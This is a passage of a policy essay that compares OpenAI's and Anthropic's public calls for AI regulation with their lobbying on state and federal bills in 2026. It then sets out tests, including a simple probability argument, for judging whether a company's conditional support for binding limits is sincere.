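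"We want a federal law instead" is a reasonable position, and it can be tested by whether the company supports a federal bill when one appears. OpenAI partly passed that test in September 2026. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, it supported the part of the FRONTIER Act that would require outside audits of the largest AI companies, and it had never backed such a federal requirement before. The bill also addressed OpenAI's stated objection, since its sponsors wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported.

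OpenAI's record in the states is worse. A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would require big developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic was at odds with the other companies over it. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat audit requirements in Massachusetts and elsewhere. Axios quoted his complaint that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid their lobbyists to do "the very opposite". Yet Pielemeier and colleagues found that by November OpenAI's policy agenda listed independent audits among three things every state law should require. Bores's charge will look out of date if OpenAI's lobbyists now support the Massachusetts proposal, but if they keep fighting it, the agenda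 will look like cover for their lobbying.

Anthropic had the best record until October. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, Amodei wrote that it had helped to pass California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. These laws make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. A company like Anthropic has to change little to comply, since it already published much of this, so supporting the laws is only modest evidence of sincerity. But in the same essay he asked for much stronger rules, under which the government would authorise and inspect outside testers and could block dangerous models.

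Then *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) shows how far the draft fell short of the essay. Evaluators could certify themselves. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would have to consider the harm to the developer. The department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including the three that Anthropic had helped pass.

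The bill did have good provisions on security and on AI that automates research. Anthropic also had some reason to fear arbitrary government decisions, because the government had restricted its models that summer. Someone who wants higher taxes might also want strong rights of appeal if the tax office had recently singled her out. That fear could explain the court's role, but it less easily explains the ban on ever setting standards, since clear standards would make arbitrary decisions harder.

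*Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reports that the leak put Anthropic on the defensive. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. By the end of November, Amodei was again asking for a power to block models and for states' freedom to pass stricter laws. Until the leak, Anthropic had lobbied for weaker rules than its essays supported, which is a good reason to judge companies by the texts they give to lawmakers.

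### The bills of December 2026

In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups set a minimum against which to compare such texts. They asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and no weakening of strong state laws. The letter responded to negotiations in the Senate Commerce Committee. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the most supportive of these talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the result would let the industry police itself.

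By 4 December members of Congress had proposed three serious bills, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Anthropic's October draft is poor by comparison.

| Text | Binding government standards | Independent checks | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's October draft | None | Required, but evaluators certify themselves | Overridden |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | None | Independent organisations | Kept |
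| MONITOR Act | Approval needed before release | Independent organisations | Kept |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Yes | Government evaluators inside the companies | Kept |

The SAFE AI Act is closest to what the companies' leaders say they want. It would let a federal agency limit how fast a company's models become more capable and require meaningful human oversight of AI research. Its main weakness is that most of its measures would not start for 18 months. A company could sincerely object to that delay, or to the clause that makes developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties. But Amodei and Altman would find it hard to oppose the bill's main provisions, because Amodei has asked for a speed limit and said that companies should stay liable, and Altman has called for limits on the whole industry.

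Supporting a bill can also be self-serving. Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* reported that David Sacks accused Anthropic in 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Critics of the regulators that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis have each proposed similarly argue that large companies already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups don't.

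Amodei answered in August that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies", according to Fortune (2026). Thresholds help to show whether that is true, because a rule that applies only to models costing more than $100 million to train does not burden a start-up that spends $5 million. The leaked draft suggests a danger that a company with influence over a rule will make it too weak, whereas Sacks warned that the company would make it too hard on small competitors.

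### Four tests of conditional support

Opposing one bill is weak evidence that a company is insincere, because a sincere company may dislike the bill's details. Repeated opposition is much stronger evidence. Suppose a critic thinks a company is as likely to be sincere as not. Suppose also that a sincere company would oppose half of all serious bills for good reasons, and an insincere one would oppose 95 percent. After the company opposes one bill, the critic should put the chance that it is sincere at about 34 percent. After it opposes four out of four, the chance should be about 7 percent. This assumes that the bills have separate faults. If one good objection applies to all four, the later refusals add little evidence. By comparison, learning that a millionaire had paid no extra tax lowered the estimated chance of sincerity only from 50 percent to 49.98 percent.

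The test counts only bills that would burden the company. A company that endorses a disclosure law and quietly weakens an audit law fails, even if it has supported as many bills as it has opposed.

A company can also offer to act if others do, as Buffett did when he offered to match payments. No AI company has yet named the rivals whose restraint it would match, though antitrust law is a fair reason for caution. An offer means more if the others might accept it. If it depends on every developer in the world, including those in China, an insincere company can make it with almost no risk of having to act.

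Some steps work even if other companies don't take them, because rivals can't undo them. A company can admit outside evaluators, contain its own agents properly, tell the public about accidents, and stop lobbying against rules it says it wants. A company in the lead can also pause, as long as the pause is shorter than its lead. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a clearer example of such a pause than OpenAI's pauses, which followed accidents. A company that declines all of these steps can't blame the race, since none of them would make it lose its lead.

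The last test is whether the company keeps its promises. Conditional support is a promise about the future, and Anthropic has already withdrawn its promise to pause, so its rivals have reason to doubt what it says it will do. OpenAI avoided this problem by promising to hold back only "as needed", but that promise gives others little assurance because it is hard to break.

Anthropic could repair some of the damage by making promises that outsiders can check. For example, it could let METR announce, without asking permission, whether the company had kept its 14-day wait for each new model. Rivals would then know within weeks, and could decide whether to match the wait without having to trust Anthropic's own account.

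These tests of conditional support apply only to companies that say they want binding limits. They don't apply to Meta, which rejects government review before release and has not asked for a slowdown. Meta may still have a duty to slow down, just as a rich person who thinks all redistribution is theft may still have a duty to give.
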